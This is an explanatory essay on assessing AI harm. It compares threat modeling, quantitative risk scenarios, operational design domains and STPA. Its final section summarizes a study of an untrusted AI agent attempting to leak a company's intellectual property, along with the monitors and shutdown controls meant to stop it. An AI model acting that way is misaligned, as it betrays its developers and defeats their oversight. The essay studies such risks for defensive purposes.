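According to Khlaaf, security protects a system from its surroundings, especially from adversaries, while safety protects people, property and the natural environment from the system. Threat modeling belongs to security, so Khlaaf considers it a poor way to measure the harm an AI system could do. It can still be useful within a wider safety assessment, because an attacker who takes control of a system may use it to hurt people.

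*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that a system's owner sets its security policy, whereas society decides how much risk is tolerable. The paper argues that AI developers confuse the two when they test whether models can help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. These tests are supposed to assess harm to the world, but they measure what the model can do and how tightly the developer contains it, against standards the developer chose.

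Phishing, in which a scammer sends an email to trick someone into giving up a password or opening a dangerous file, shows how the diagram can omit the source of harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used this example in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. A phishing email may only mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the linked web page, which isn't in the model's input, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

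On a diagram of this scam, only two arrows touch the model, one for the scammer's request and one for the email the model returns. The scammer then sends the email to the victim, who types a password into the fake page. Everything inside the trust boundary has worked correctly, and a security diagram leaves out the arrows for these later steps because they run between external entities.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

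Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from cases like this that, with a few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask whether AI is safe without first specifying a context. A student's homework question looks like anyone else's question. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading part later. They therefore recommend putting most defenses against misuse outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

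The importance of context is not very controversial. Participants in a workshop organized for the US National Science Foundation agreed on it, according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). In one of their examples, a robot that spills water does less harm in a lab than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

Sexual images of children are an exception because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images of adults who hadn't consented as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model can't tell who has consented. Many developers have their models refuse to make any nude images instead, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is a worthwhile trade, unlike a ban on emails. They concede quite a lot with this correction, because it means that a fix to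 the model can make sense even when the model lacks the context, as long as the fix doesn't block too much legitimate use.

O'Keefe, in *Jural Networks*, a newsletter on AI and law, replied in May 2024 that AI safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. In O'Keefe's view, other measures belong in the system around the model or in the place where people use it, and choosing between them takes skill. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because the essay is mostly about whether anyone can judge safety without a context, while the reply is about where to put the safeguards.

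When nobody can list the deployments, changing the model itself has the advantage that the change is present wherever the model is deployed. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a program that evaluates job applicants is risky because of how people use it, while a general-purpose model's capabilities can pose threats whatever its intended use.

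Some evidence also suggests that developers can limit capabilities selectively. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an experiment in filtering medical content out of training data. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on the filtered data needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to do as well on medicine as a model trained on the unfiltered data. Medicine was the test case, and a developer worried about weapons would filter other subjects.

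Filtering has its own version of the email problem, since a model that knows less biology is also less useful to honest biologists. A customer may also be able to restore the removed knowledge by training the model further or connecting it to a search engine. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, divides the methods into those that act on the training data, on the model and on the system around it. Each type fails in characteristic ways when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them.

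Some of the essay's factual claims only describe the models of early 2024. It treated a model that could carry out a whole cyberattack, from researching the target to covering its tracks, as something to watch for, and it rated the added risk from open models that find security holes as low. Models have since become far better with software. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the programming problems, and Kimi K3, an open model, solved 97.5%. A risk estimate based on 2024 models is little use for these, even though fixing programs is different from breaking into them. The essay's remark that adversaries can easily get around a model's safety training is now true of only some leading models.

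Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that would-be bioterrorists could already find the information they needed online, and that their real difficulties lay in the laboratory. This argument also needs revisiting, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 when they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

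An agent can have context that a chatbot lacks. A chatbot asked to write an email can't see what the link leads to, but an agent that also builds the fake page can see the malicious part and could refuse. The scammer can avoid this by giving the two jobs to separate agents or by making the page by hand. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that what an agent reads still doesn't include what the user really intends or what the user has the authority to do.

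### A component without a specification

Users' intentions are hidden from ordinary programs too, but engineers know what those programs are supposed to do. STRIDE depends on that knowledge. A team can't recognize elevation of privilege, for example, without some idea of what the program should allow.

Engineers who certify safety-critical software assume they can work out what it will do from how they designed and built it. Khlaaf points out that this assumption fails for machine learning, where the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. The developer chooses the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but no programmer wrote the part that translates Portuguese or explains organic chemistry. Some developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, but these are goals for training, and the trained model may not meet them.

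If the clinic from the earlier example replaces its booking program with a language model, the team might ask whether a visitor could get it to reveal someone else's appointment. An engineer could check this in the old program by reading the code that looks up appointments. With the model, the engineer can test a few hundred requests or put an ordinary program in front of the database to do the checking. The old program could also only book appointments, whereas the model can do unrelated tasks, such as writing phishing emails.

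*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the consequences for people who certify such systems. Larger scale, further training or new scaffolding can produce capabilities that no one listed as requirements. A company that builds on someone else's model may also find that the supplier has updated it, so the configuration its assessors approved is no longer the one running.

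### The comparison with operating systems and code libraries

An experienced engineer might object that this argument would also rule out threat-modelling operating systems and code libraries, though security engineers threat-model both. The makers of an operating system don't know where it will run, and the author of a code library may never meet its users. Trail of Bits, the firm that published Khlaaf's paper, mentions the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) among the software it has helped to secure.

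Engineers who build operating systems and libraries can draw a data-flow diagram because they include only the component and its interface, and treat everything that calls it as an external entity that may be hostile. Then they work out what the component guarantees. An operating system guarantees that a program can't read another user's files without permission. This guarantee is the same on a phone and in a hospital, so the engineers don't need a diagram of either. A library's documentation explains what input each function accepts and what the caller has to check first. Whoever builds the larger system draws the diagram of that system and relies on these guarantees.

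This is a good answer to the argument from open deployments, if that argument stands alone. Much of the method also carries over to AI. A model's developer can draw the servers that run it, the customers' accounts, the stored conversations and the parameter files, then look for ways one customer could read another's data. In *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack first asks whether an organization trains its own model, runs somebody else's, or calls one over the internet, and what it wants the model for. An organization that calls someone else's model has to worry about the information it gives away in each call. But Shostack grants that AI could change so much that the list of risks is nearly endless.

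The comparison fails on guarantees about behavior. Ordinary software often doesn't behave as documented, but engineers can usually find the faulty code and fix it for everyone. If a model gives someone dangerous instructions, the developer can train it to refuse, but can't show that no other wording, tool or scaffold would get the same instructions out of it. Gringras's results suggest that even a well-measured tendency can shift in either direction once someone builds the model into a larger system. A customer therefore can't rely on a model's good behavior the way a programmer relies on a library's documentation.

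The comparison with Linux breaks down over outward harm, because nobody asks the people who maintain Linux to keep scammers from using it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI developers should be treated much the same way, and compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. But they also want testers to find out what new abilities a model gives attackers, so that others can prepare, and hardly anyone would ask that about a new version of Linux. To find this out, an assessor needs some account of how an ability could lead to harm, but not a diagram of every deployment.

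## Replacing the system with scenarios of harm

An assessor who can't draw the system can still describe how the model could contribute to harm. This description is called a risk scenario, or a harm pathway when it is divided into steps from a model capability to a concrete harm. The assessor doesn't need to know which products will use the model. If criminals use a model to defraud companies, for example, it matters little whether they reach it through a chatbot, a programming interface or a downloaded copy.

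The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. It then advises them to look for the stages where an attacker would need AI or get a big advantage from it. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the forum adds that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders, because many of the abilities that help attackers also help defenders.

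### A fraud scenario in place of a diagram

The following example and its numbers are invented. Criminals pose as a company's supplier and ask the company to send its next payment to a new bank account. To succeed, they have to find out what the company owes the supplier, persuade someone in accounts that the request is genuine, and get through a phone call with a manager who knows the supplier and asks about the change.

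Most parts of a data-flow diagram have a rough counterpart here:

| On the diagram | In the scenario | In the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| External entities and processes | Actor, target and method | Criminal gangs, medium-sized companies, a false change of bank details |
| Data flows | Steps | Learning about the debt, persuading the accounts department, getting through the call |
| Trust boundaries | Hard steps | The phone call |

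The match is only approximate. An arrow on a diagram shows where data normally goes, while a step in a scenario is something an attacker has to accomplish. Engineers draw a trust boundary where they think someone should check what crosses it. A hard step is a place where attackers often fail, and the reason may have nothing to do with software. In this scenario, the step is hard because the manager knows the supplier's voice. Data stores have no real counterpart in a scenario.

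With numbers attached, a scenario gives an estimate of harm:

expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

Suppose there are 100 gangs, each of which makes 4 attempts a year. The three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, each assuming that the earlier steps worked. The probability that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, so 400 attempts lead to 20 successful frauds. At $2 million each, the frauds cost $40 million a year.

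Now suppose a new AI model can imitate the supplier's voice in a live conversation, and this raises the last probability from 0.25 to 0.5. The gangs then succeed 40 times a year, and the damage doubles to $80 million. Assessors call this kind of increase "uplift".

The example also shows which capability to test. Doubling any factor in the formula doubles the damage, but a probability can't go above 1. If AI made the first step certain to succeed, the damage would rise to $80 million. Making the second step certain would raise it to $100 million, and making the phone call certain would raise it to $160 million. AI could add the most damage at the phone call because it is the hardest step, so the assessor should test whether the model can keep up a voice impersonation while someone asks it questions.

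The number of gangs has no such ceiling. If the model let 1,000 gangs do what only 100 could do before, the damage would reach $400 million without any step becoming easier. The assessor should therefore also test how much the model helps people with no experience of fraud.

Defenders can use the same arithmetic. If banks held every payment to a new account for two days and this stopped half of the frauds, the $80 million would fall back to $40 million without any change to the model.

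### SaferAI's six steps

Most leading AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when tests show that a model exceeds them. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, objects that this process doesn't measure harm, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards are sufficient. Aviation regulators can require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours because engineers estimate how often such failures happen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method for making similar estimates for AI. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks.

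They start by choosing scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a method of attack. The actors come from a five-level scale by RAND, a research institute, that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. The targets come from lists of critical industries, and the methods from records of real attacks. This gives 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defense sites, and favor attacks that are already common and that AI seems likely to help with. They ended up with nine scenarios in the cyber study. In one, attackers from the middle of the scale break into a small business through software that is open to the internet, steal and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom.

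The second step is to break each scenario down into the four factors of the formula, and to break the probability of success down into the steps of the attack. The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. The model includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the attack fail.

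Murray and colleagues considered drawing a typical network for each kind of target and working out the routes through it. They decided against this because no single network could represent all the others, there is little data on particular setups, and the experts might have had more estimates to make than they could manage. So although assessors in cybersecurity know how to draw networks, Murray and colleagues did without a drawing when they needed results that held for many systems.

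They also had to decide how finely to divide the attack. Narrow steps are easier for experts to judge and easier to match to a particular AI test. But a list of specific routes into a network will leave some out, whereas an expert asked only whether a state could get in can allow for any route they know of.

For the third step, Murray and colleagues estimate each factor as it would be without AI. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a report from the research organization GovAI, also addresses the need for a baseline. Companies and governments would like to act once AI makes cybercrime substantially worse, but a limit such as a 10% increase is of little use without an estimate of how much cybercrime there is already. The data is poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. Murray and colleagues had outside experts review their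 estimates, and tested one reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring, but they tested only one person, and a wrong number is easier to spot than a missing step.

Fourth, they choose indicators, measurements of an AI model that give a clue to each factor. The best evidence would come from experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI, but these are expensive and soon go out of date, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. From more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks they chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking contests, and BountyBench, which has 40 real security holes that people had found for rewards. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which matters a lot in phishing.

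The fifth step connects the indicators to the factors. Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one a model can solve, and to estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given step of the attack. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

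The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five levels of capability, so each expert had to make 50 such judgments in each round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's post about the work on the LessWrong forum, this scenario took eight weeks and $10,000. At that price, all 560 combinations would cost $5.6 million. A large AI company could easily afford that but would struggle to find the experts. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then looked for implausible answers.

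In the last step, a simulation turns each expert's numbers into a range of values, some more likely than others. It then picks one value for every factor, multiplies them together, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible annual damages, which allows claims such as "we are 90% confident that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion".

The spread affects the average. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a curve with this mean:

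mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose an expert on the invented fraud thinks the average loss is most likely $2 million but could be from $0.5 million to $9.5 million. The mean is then (0.5 + 8 + 9.5) / 6 = $3 million, and the expected damage without AI is $60 million a year instead of $40 million.

### Results for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The biggest increase was for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained all the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

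The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated damage went down. The simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time might mislead these attackers or get in their way. But part of the decrease seems to be an artifact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, and this alone lowers the mean. If they put the average loss in the fraud example between $1 million and $3 million, with $2 million still the most likely, the mean would fall from $3 million to $2 million. The expected damage would drop by a third even though nobody thought AI made fraud less profitable.

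The simulated experts also disagreed with the human experts in the scenario that both estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. Since eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts, the study may well underestimate the effect of AI.

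Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They assume that attackers have got around all the model's safeguards and that defenders don't respond. The figures for "current" AI are also a year old, and are for systems that solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Models have improved so much since then that the higher, less certain estimates for a model able to solve every task are probably more relevant now.

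A more lasting result is that AI changes which step is hardest. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining higher privileges on a machine than moving to other machines, but with the AI of late 2025 they had more trouble moving. In the fraud example, the phone call is the hardest step until AI raises its probability of success to 0.5. The hardest step is then persuading the accounts department, at 0.4, and an assessor who keeps testing for voice impersonation will be testing the wrong step.

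### Pathways without numbers

Some harms don't fit the formula because they have no attacker. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws flowcharts for six kinds of risk, each leading from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the cyber flowchart the hazard is a model that is good at hacking, the event is an attack, and the consequence might be damage to critical infrastructure. Chin calls this "risk pathway modeling" and avoids the term "threat modeling", which suggests that someone is making the threat.

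In the flowchart for gradual loss of control, companies adopt capable AI because it is useful, AI takes over people's jobs, and people end up unable to pay for what they need. Nobody in this scenario is carrying out a plan, so there are no attempts that an analyst could count and no steps at which a plan could fail. Murray and colleagues say they don't claim their method works for slow, diffuse harms such as labor market disruption. SaferAI is working on a separate, less quantitative approach for loss of control.

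The flowcharts are mainly useful for deciding where to intervene. For cyberattacks, a developer can limit the model's hacking ability, defenders can strengthen their systems, and governments can prepare to limit the damage. For gradual loss of control, Chin thinks it would be hard to do much about the model, since most people want capable AI, and puts more hope in managing AI's effects on society. In the environmental flowchart, the hazard is data centers that use a lot of energy, which no test of a model's capabilities would reveal.

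But the flowcharts can't show how much any of these measures would help, because they don't include probabilities. Chin also acknowledges that each one shows only one of many possible scenarios. The flowchart for sudden loss of control is based on a work of fiction, since people who worry about this risk tend to argue that it is the likely outcome of building a superintelligent AI and seldom describe how it would happen. For geopolitical conflict, Chin writes that any event could be the trigger, which is of little use to an assessor.

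### What companies publish

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. On risk modeling, Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the others scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios or causal pathways.

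One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated break-in at a large company with up-to-date software and best-practice security. Meta also lists the capability that would make this possible, solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. The reasoning is the same as in the fraud example, but without the numbers. xAI describes five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon and tries to identify the critical ones.

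None of the twelve companies publishes the probability or severity of its scenarios. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA has a formula for scoring risk, but neither company connects its ratings to a scenario. No company scored above 10% for having a way to discover new types of risk. Most frameworks cover only two to four familiar types, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

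These scores need some care. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, and a company may do much more in private than it promises in public. The reviewers were also from SaferAI, some of them had helped to develop its method, and they were grading companies against an ideal that SaferAI had itself proposed. They assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. But the absence of published probabilities is a plain fact about the documents, whatever one thinks of the scoring. It means that outsiders can't check why a company set a threshold where it did. (European rules now require developers of the most capable models to work out scenarios, though not necessarily to publish them.)

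### How to know when the list is complete

A team that works through a data-flow diagram has a finite list of questions, but an assessor who works from scenarios has no way to know how many there are. The 560 combinations come from lists of known attackers, targets and methods, so they can leave out new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues mention one that would be missing, in which the attacker is an AI agent that uses a new kind of self-spreading program against self-driving cars.

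Steps can be missing too. Suppose the gangs in the fraud example could also bribe someone in the accounts department, that bribery works one time in 20, and that they try both routes every time. If the two routes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975. The expected damage is then $78 million, but an assessor who hadn't thought of bribery would have estimated $40 million.

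The standard statistical way to allow for causes that a model leaves out is to add a "leak" term. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. A nonzero value would have required them to estimate the effect of causes they hadn't thought of.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that the problem is more basic than poor data, because someone has to be able to list the possible outcomes before anyone can assign probabilities to them. Regulators assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to look for it. The simplest insurance models add up the losses from each catastrophe over time, so they need a distribution of possible loss sizes, which nobody can supply without some idea of what could go wrong.

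They sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that, as they put it, God alone knows. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's term for assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. SaferAI's preference for attacks that are already common makes its estimates easier to support with data but also vulnerable to this mistake.

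The diagram's advantage should not be overstated, since the students Scandariato and colleagues observed had one and still missed nearly two thirds of the threats. But any threat they missed had to involve the newspaper system they were analysing, so two experts could examine that system and count the misses. Experts assessing a general-purpose model have no comparable system to examine.

Murray and colleagues reply that they look only 12 months ahead, and that entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over that period. They recommend modeling extreme events separately. Their reply is reasonable for ransomware, which is common and changes gradually, but less convincing for the catastrophes that company frameworks cover, most of which have never happened.

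Carpenter and colleagues still want assessors to use scenarios, but many more of them and in greater detail. One group would write the stories, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. They would then publish the results and start again. The idea comes from a US government program for terrorism insurance, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive material. The instructions gave the street corner, the time of day, the weight of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack has ever happened, but the insurers could still compare the scenario with the buildings and workers they covered.

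In each round, people imagine some events they hadn't imagined before. Carpenter and colleagues think the process could also calm people, since a frightening story may look much less likely once someone has to spell out every step. They admit it can't remove all the uncertainty. It also doesn't show how much remains unimagined, so nobody would know when to stop.

### Whether to trust the estimates

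Even if the list of scenarios were good enough, the numbers would still rest on judgment, and small errors compound. If an expert overestimates each of the ten factors in the ransomware scenario by 20%, their product will be about six times the correct value (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but experts who share a wrong idea about AI will tend to err in the same direction.

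In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader named Fabien asks whether it would be better to show cybersecurity experts what a model can do and ask them directly how much damage they expect. Fabien mainly objects that the formula leaves out considerations that could each change the answer completely. For instance, if attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them, and if they become too damaging, defenders will spend more to stop them.

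Either effect could easily outweigh the original one in the fraud example. If the higher success rate attracts another 50 gangs, the damage rises from $80 million to $120 million. If companies respond by requiring suppliers to change their bank details in person, the damage could drop below the original $40 million. An expert who gives a single overall figure can at least try to allow for such reactions.

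SaferAI's researchers answer that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. With a broad question, experts may imagine different scenarios without realizing it. The researchers also cite a textbook on expert judgment in favor of breaking questions up, though they note that the studies behind it are old. They also argue that one overall figure doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it can't help anyone decide which capability to test or which defense to pay for.

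Fabien replies that if experts agree on all the narrow questions but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the organizers combined the answers, and that the method hides this disagreement. SaferAI's researchers accept that the biggest drawback of their models is probably that they leave out how attackers and defenders react. They would also like to ask for overall estimates and use them to check the detailed ones.

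In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) took an approach closer to the one Fabien prefers. They asked experts to estimate the damage from computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves, with and without a particular AI capability being widely available. When the experts assumed it was, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. A company can conclude from these estimates that the capability is worth testing for, without needing a formula for every step. But the sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most. Breaking the risk into steps should make that sort of question easier to settle.

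There is not yet much evidence on which approach is more accurate. SaferAI hasn't checked its models against real incidents, and doing so will be hard while AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly.

SaferAI points to nuclear power as an example. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study to estimate the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the commission withdrew its support for some of the findings in 1979. But the study had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor events, and the accident at Three Mile Island later that year began with such events. Doing the study also forced people to write down their assumptions, so that others could challenge them one by one.

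This is a good argument for publishing rough estimates, and the disagreement with Fabien is an example of how they help. It is a weaker argument for expecting AI estimates to improve as nuclear ones did, because the engineers who studied reactors had a system model. They had the plans of actual plants and could trace what would happen if a particular valve stuck or a pump lost power.

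## Limiting the conditions of use, and drawing control instead of data

The engineers who studied reactors could start from the plans of a plant. Safety engineering offers two ways to give AI assessors something similarly definite. One is to write down the conditions under which people may use a model and assess it only under those conditions. The other is to draw a diagram of the people, teams and programs that control an AI system, showing the orders they give and the information they get back.

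### Operational design domains

In automated driving, an operational design domain covers conditions such as road layout, speed limits and weather. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that a car can drive itself more easily on a freeway or in a traffic jam than on city streets. Its makers can therefore try to show that it's safe on freeways, where it will seldom meet a child chasing a ball, without having to show this for everywhere else.

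The limits are useful only if the car stays within them. It has to detect when it is leaving the freeway, and the engineers have to show that it does so reliably. It also needs a safe response, such as handing control back to the driver.

Defining a domain can take a lot of detail. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) considers a car that works in France but might not work in Germany. Its engineers would have to find out whether the two countries use different road signs, whether the same sign means the same thing in both, and whether the signs are the same size, because size affects how far away the car can detect them.

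Operational design domains now play an important part in several regulatory frameworks, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes them for language-model agents. These domains would cover both what an agent can do and what it is permitted to do. For example, a robot may be able to get through a crowded hospital corridor at hours when hospital policy forbids it.

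### One model in two settings

Khlaaf considers the risk of general-purpose models intractable unless their conditions of use are limited, and noticed that existing operational design domains covered little besides roads and weather. Khlaaf's version for AI has five categories: the application, the users and other people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system where a problem arises or spreads), protected characteristics such as race and disability, and assets.

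Suppose an advertising agency uses a model to draft copy for a gym, and a hospital uses the same model to summarize patients' notes for doctors starting a shift. The categories might look like this:

| Category | Marketing copy | Patient notes |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Marketing and advertising | Human health |
| Users and others | Copywriters, the gym, people who see the ads | Doctors, the patients in the notes |
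| Vector | The gym's brief, the published ad | Hurried notes, the link to the records system |
| Protected characteristics | Age and disability of possible customers | Language, disability and health status of patients |
| Assets | The gym's reputation and budget | Medical records, doctors' time |

The assessor goes through every category, including those that seem harmless, and asks what could go wrong when they combine. At the hospital, a summary could leave out a penicillin allergy, or a patient's history could reach the wrong person. The agency has no patients, so neither can happen there, but it could publish a claim that the gym's classes cure back pain, or copy that makes older people feel unwelcome.

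Some risks appear in both settings but have very different consequences. A copywriter will probably delete a swimming pool that the model invents for the gym, but a doctor may act on an invented prescription. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-to-text system, can add phrases nobody said, which in medical records can lead to wrong lists of prescribed drugs.

Khlaaf rates each hazard by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4, and by frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The invented pool might be rated 4C and the invented prescription 1D, even though an accuracy test would score the model the same in both cases. The assessor then proposes a safeguard, rates the hazard again, and repeats these steps until the remaining risk is acceptable. Because the same fault can have different sources and consequences, Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended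 use.

The safeguards a machine needs depend on where it is used. McDermid and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it needs a limit on how hard it can press against a frail person. In the factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

A narrow use can also remove risks. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a medical advice system doesn't need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, so its designers should make sure it can't. However, Khlaaf's method doesn't show how likely a hazard is. Khlaaf leaves that to future research, so for now the letters from A to E depend heavily on the assessor's judgment.

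### How STPA works

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is based on the observation that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. Bloomfield and Rushby include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among the disasters that happened at least partly this way. Analysts using older methods mostly look for parts that could fail, while those using STPA look for ways people and machines could fail to keep a system within safe limits. Google, which trains its engineers in STPA, describes it as a paper-and-pencil method from the early 2000s.

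To use it, the hospital's analysts could first list the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned won't accept, such as harm to a patient. They could then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. One hazard is that doctors are relying on summaries that omit important information. This isn't yet a loss, because a doctor might check the full notes or the patient might mention the allergy. According to training slides from USENIX (2025), an association for computing professionals, a hazard gives you time to act.

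The second step is to draw the control structure, which consists of controllers, the actions they can take, the things they control, and the feedback they get. In a simple loop from the slides, an engineer can return an online service to its previous version, and uses error counts and customer complaints to tell whether this is necessary. At the hospital, doctors accept or correct each summary, a safety committee can suspend the tool, and the tool's supplier can update the model. The committee depends on error reports from doctors and notices from the supplier.

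For the third step, the analysts take each action and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities, which here apply to the committee's power to suspend the tool:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The committee leaves the tool running while summaries omit allergies |
| Taking it causes harm | The committee suspends a working tool during a night shift, when doctors have no time to read full notes |
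| It comes at the wrong time | The committee acts six weeks after the first reports |
| It lasts the wrong length of time | The committee brings the tool back before anyone has fixed the fault |

Lastly, the analysts work out why each of these might happen. The committee could be late because it meets once a month, because doctors correct mistakes without reporting them, or because the supplier changed the model and didn't tell anyone. The hospital could address these causes by giving someone on call the authority to suspend the tool, adding a button for reporting errors, and requiring the supplier to announce updates.

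A data-flow diagram of the tool would show notes going from the records system to the model and a summary going to the doctor. It would leave out the committee, since no patient data passes through it. It also wouldn't show that the committee hears about too few errors, because it shows where data goes, not where someone lacks information they need. But a control structure is a poor guide to where the notes are stored or which connection an outsider could attack, so it can't replace the security team's diagram.

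Google's engineers came to STPA from a similar starting point. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a USENIX article, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that the company's reliability engineers usually think about dependencies "in a linear data flow model" and look for patterns in past incidents. They argue for STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA.

STPA also avoids part of the problem of unknown deployments, because analysts can draw the staff, rules and release process of the company about to release a model before they know who its customers will be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests using STPA on such a release process, with an automated check on the model's outputs as one of the controllers.

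### What STPA has found at AI companies

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is the most detailed trial on advanced AI. It examines an AI company whose own researchers use an agent they don't fully trust. Mylius chose one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property, and drew a control structure that includes the agent, the programs that monitor it, developers, a human auditor and a security team. Mylius then identified several unsafe versions of each control action and traced four of them to their causes.

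One problem the analysis found was a delay in shutting the agent down after an attempted leak. This can happen even if nothing breaks. The security staff may lack the authority to overrule research managers who want to finish an important project, or everyone may think that closer monitoring will be enough. Another problem was that a software bug could cause a command to clear the agent's memory to fail. The analysis also found that nothing checks whether the command worked.

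Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. The study makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because Mylius compared the results with a published sketch of a safety case whose writers hadn't tried to cover everything. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The analysis also took its hazards from an existing threat model. STPA can therefore show how a known kind of harm might come about, but an assessor still needs some idea of which harms to worry about.

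The pilot study that Mylius proposes would be a fairer test. One or two people at an AI company would analyze a real system, compare their findings with the hazards the company already knows about, and track the cost. Google ran a similar pilot on the reliability of its services. According to Mylius, two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects that Google could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents, had it known about them from the start. This is encouraging, but it is Google's own estimate and concerns outages of ordinary software.

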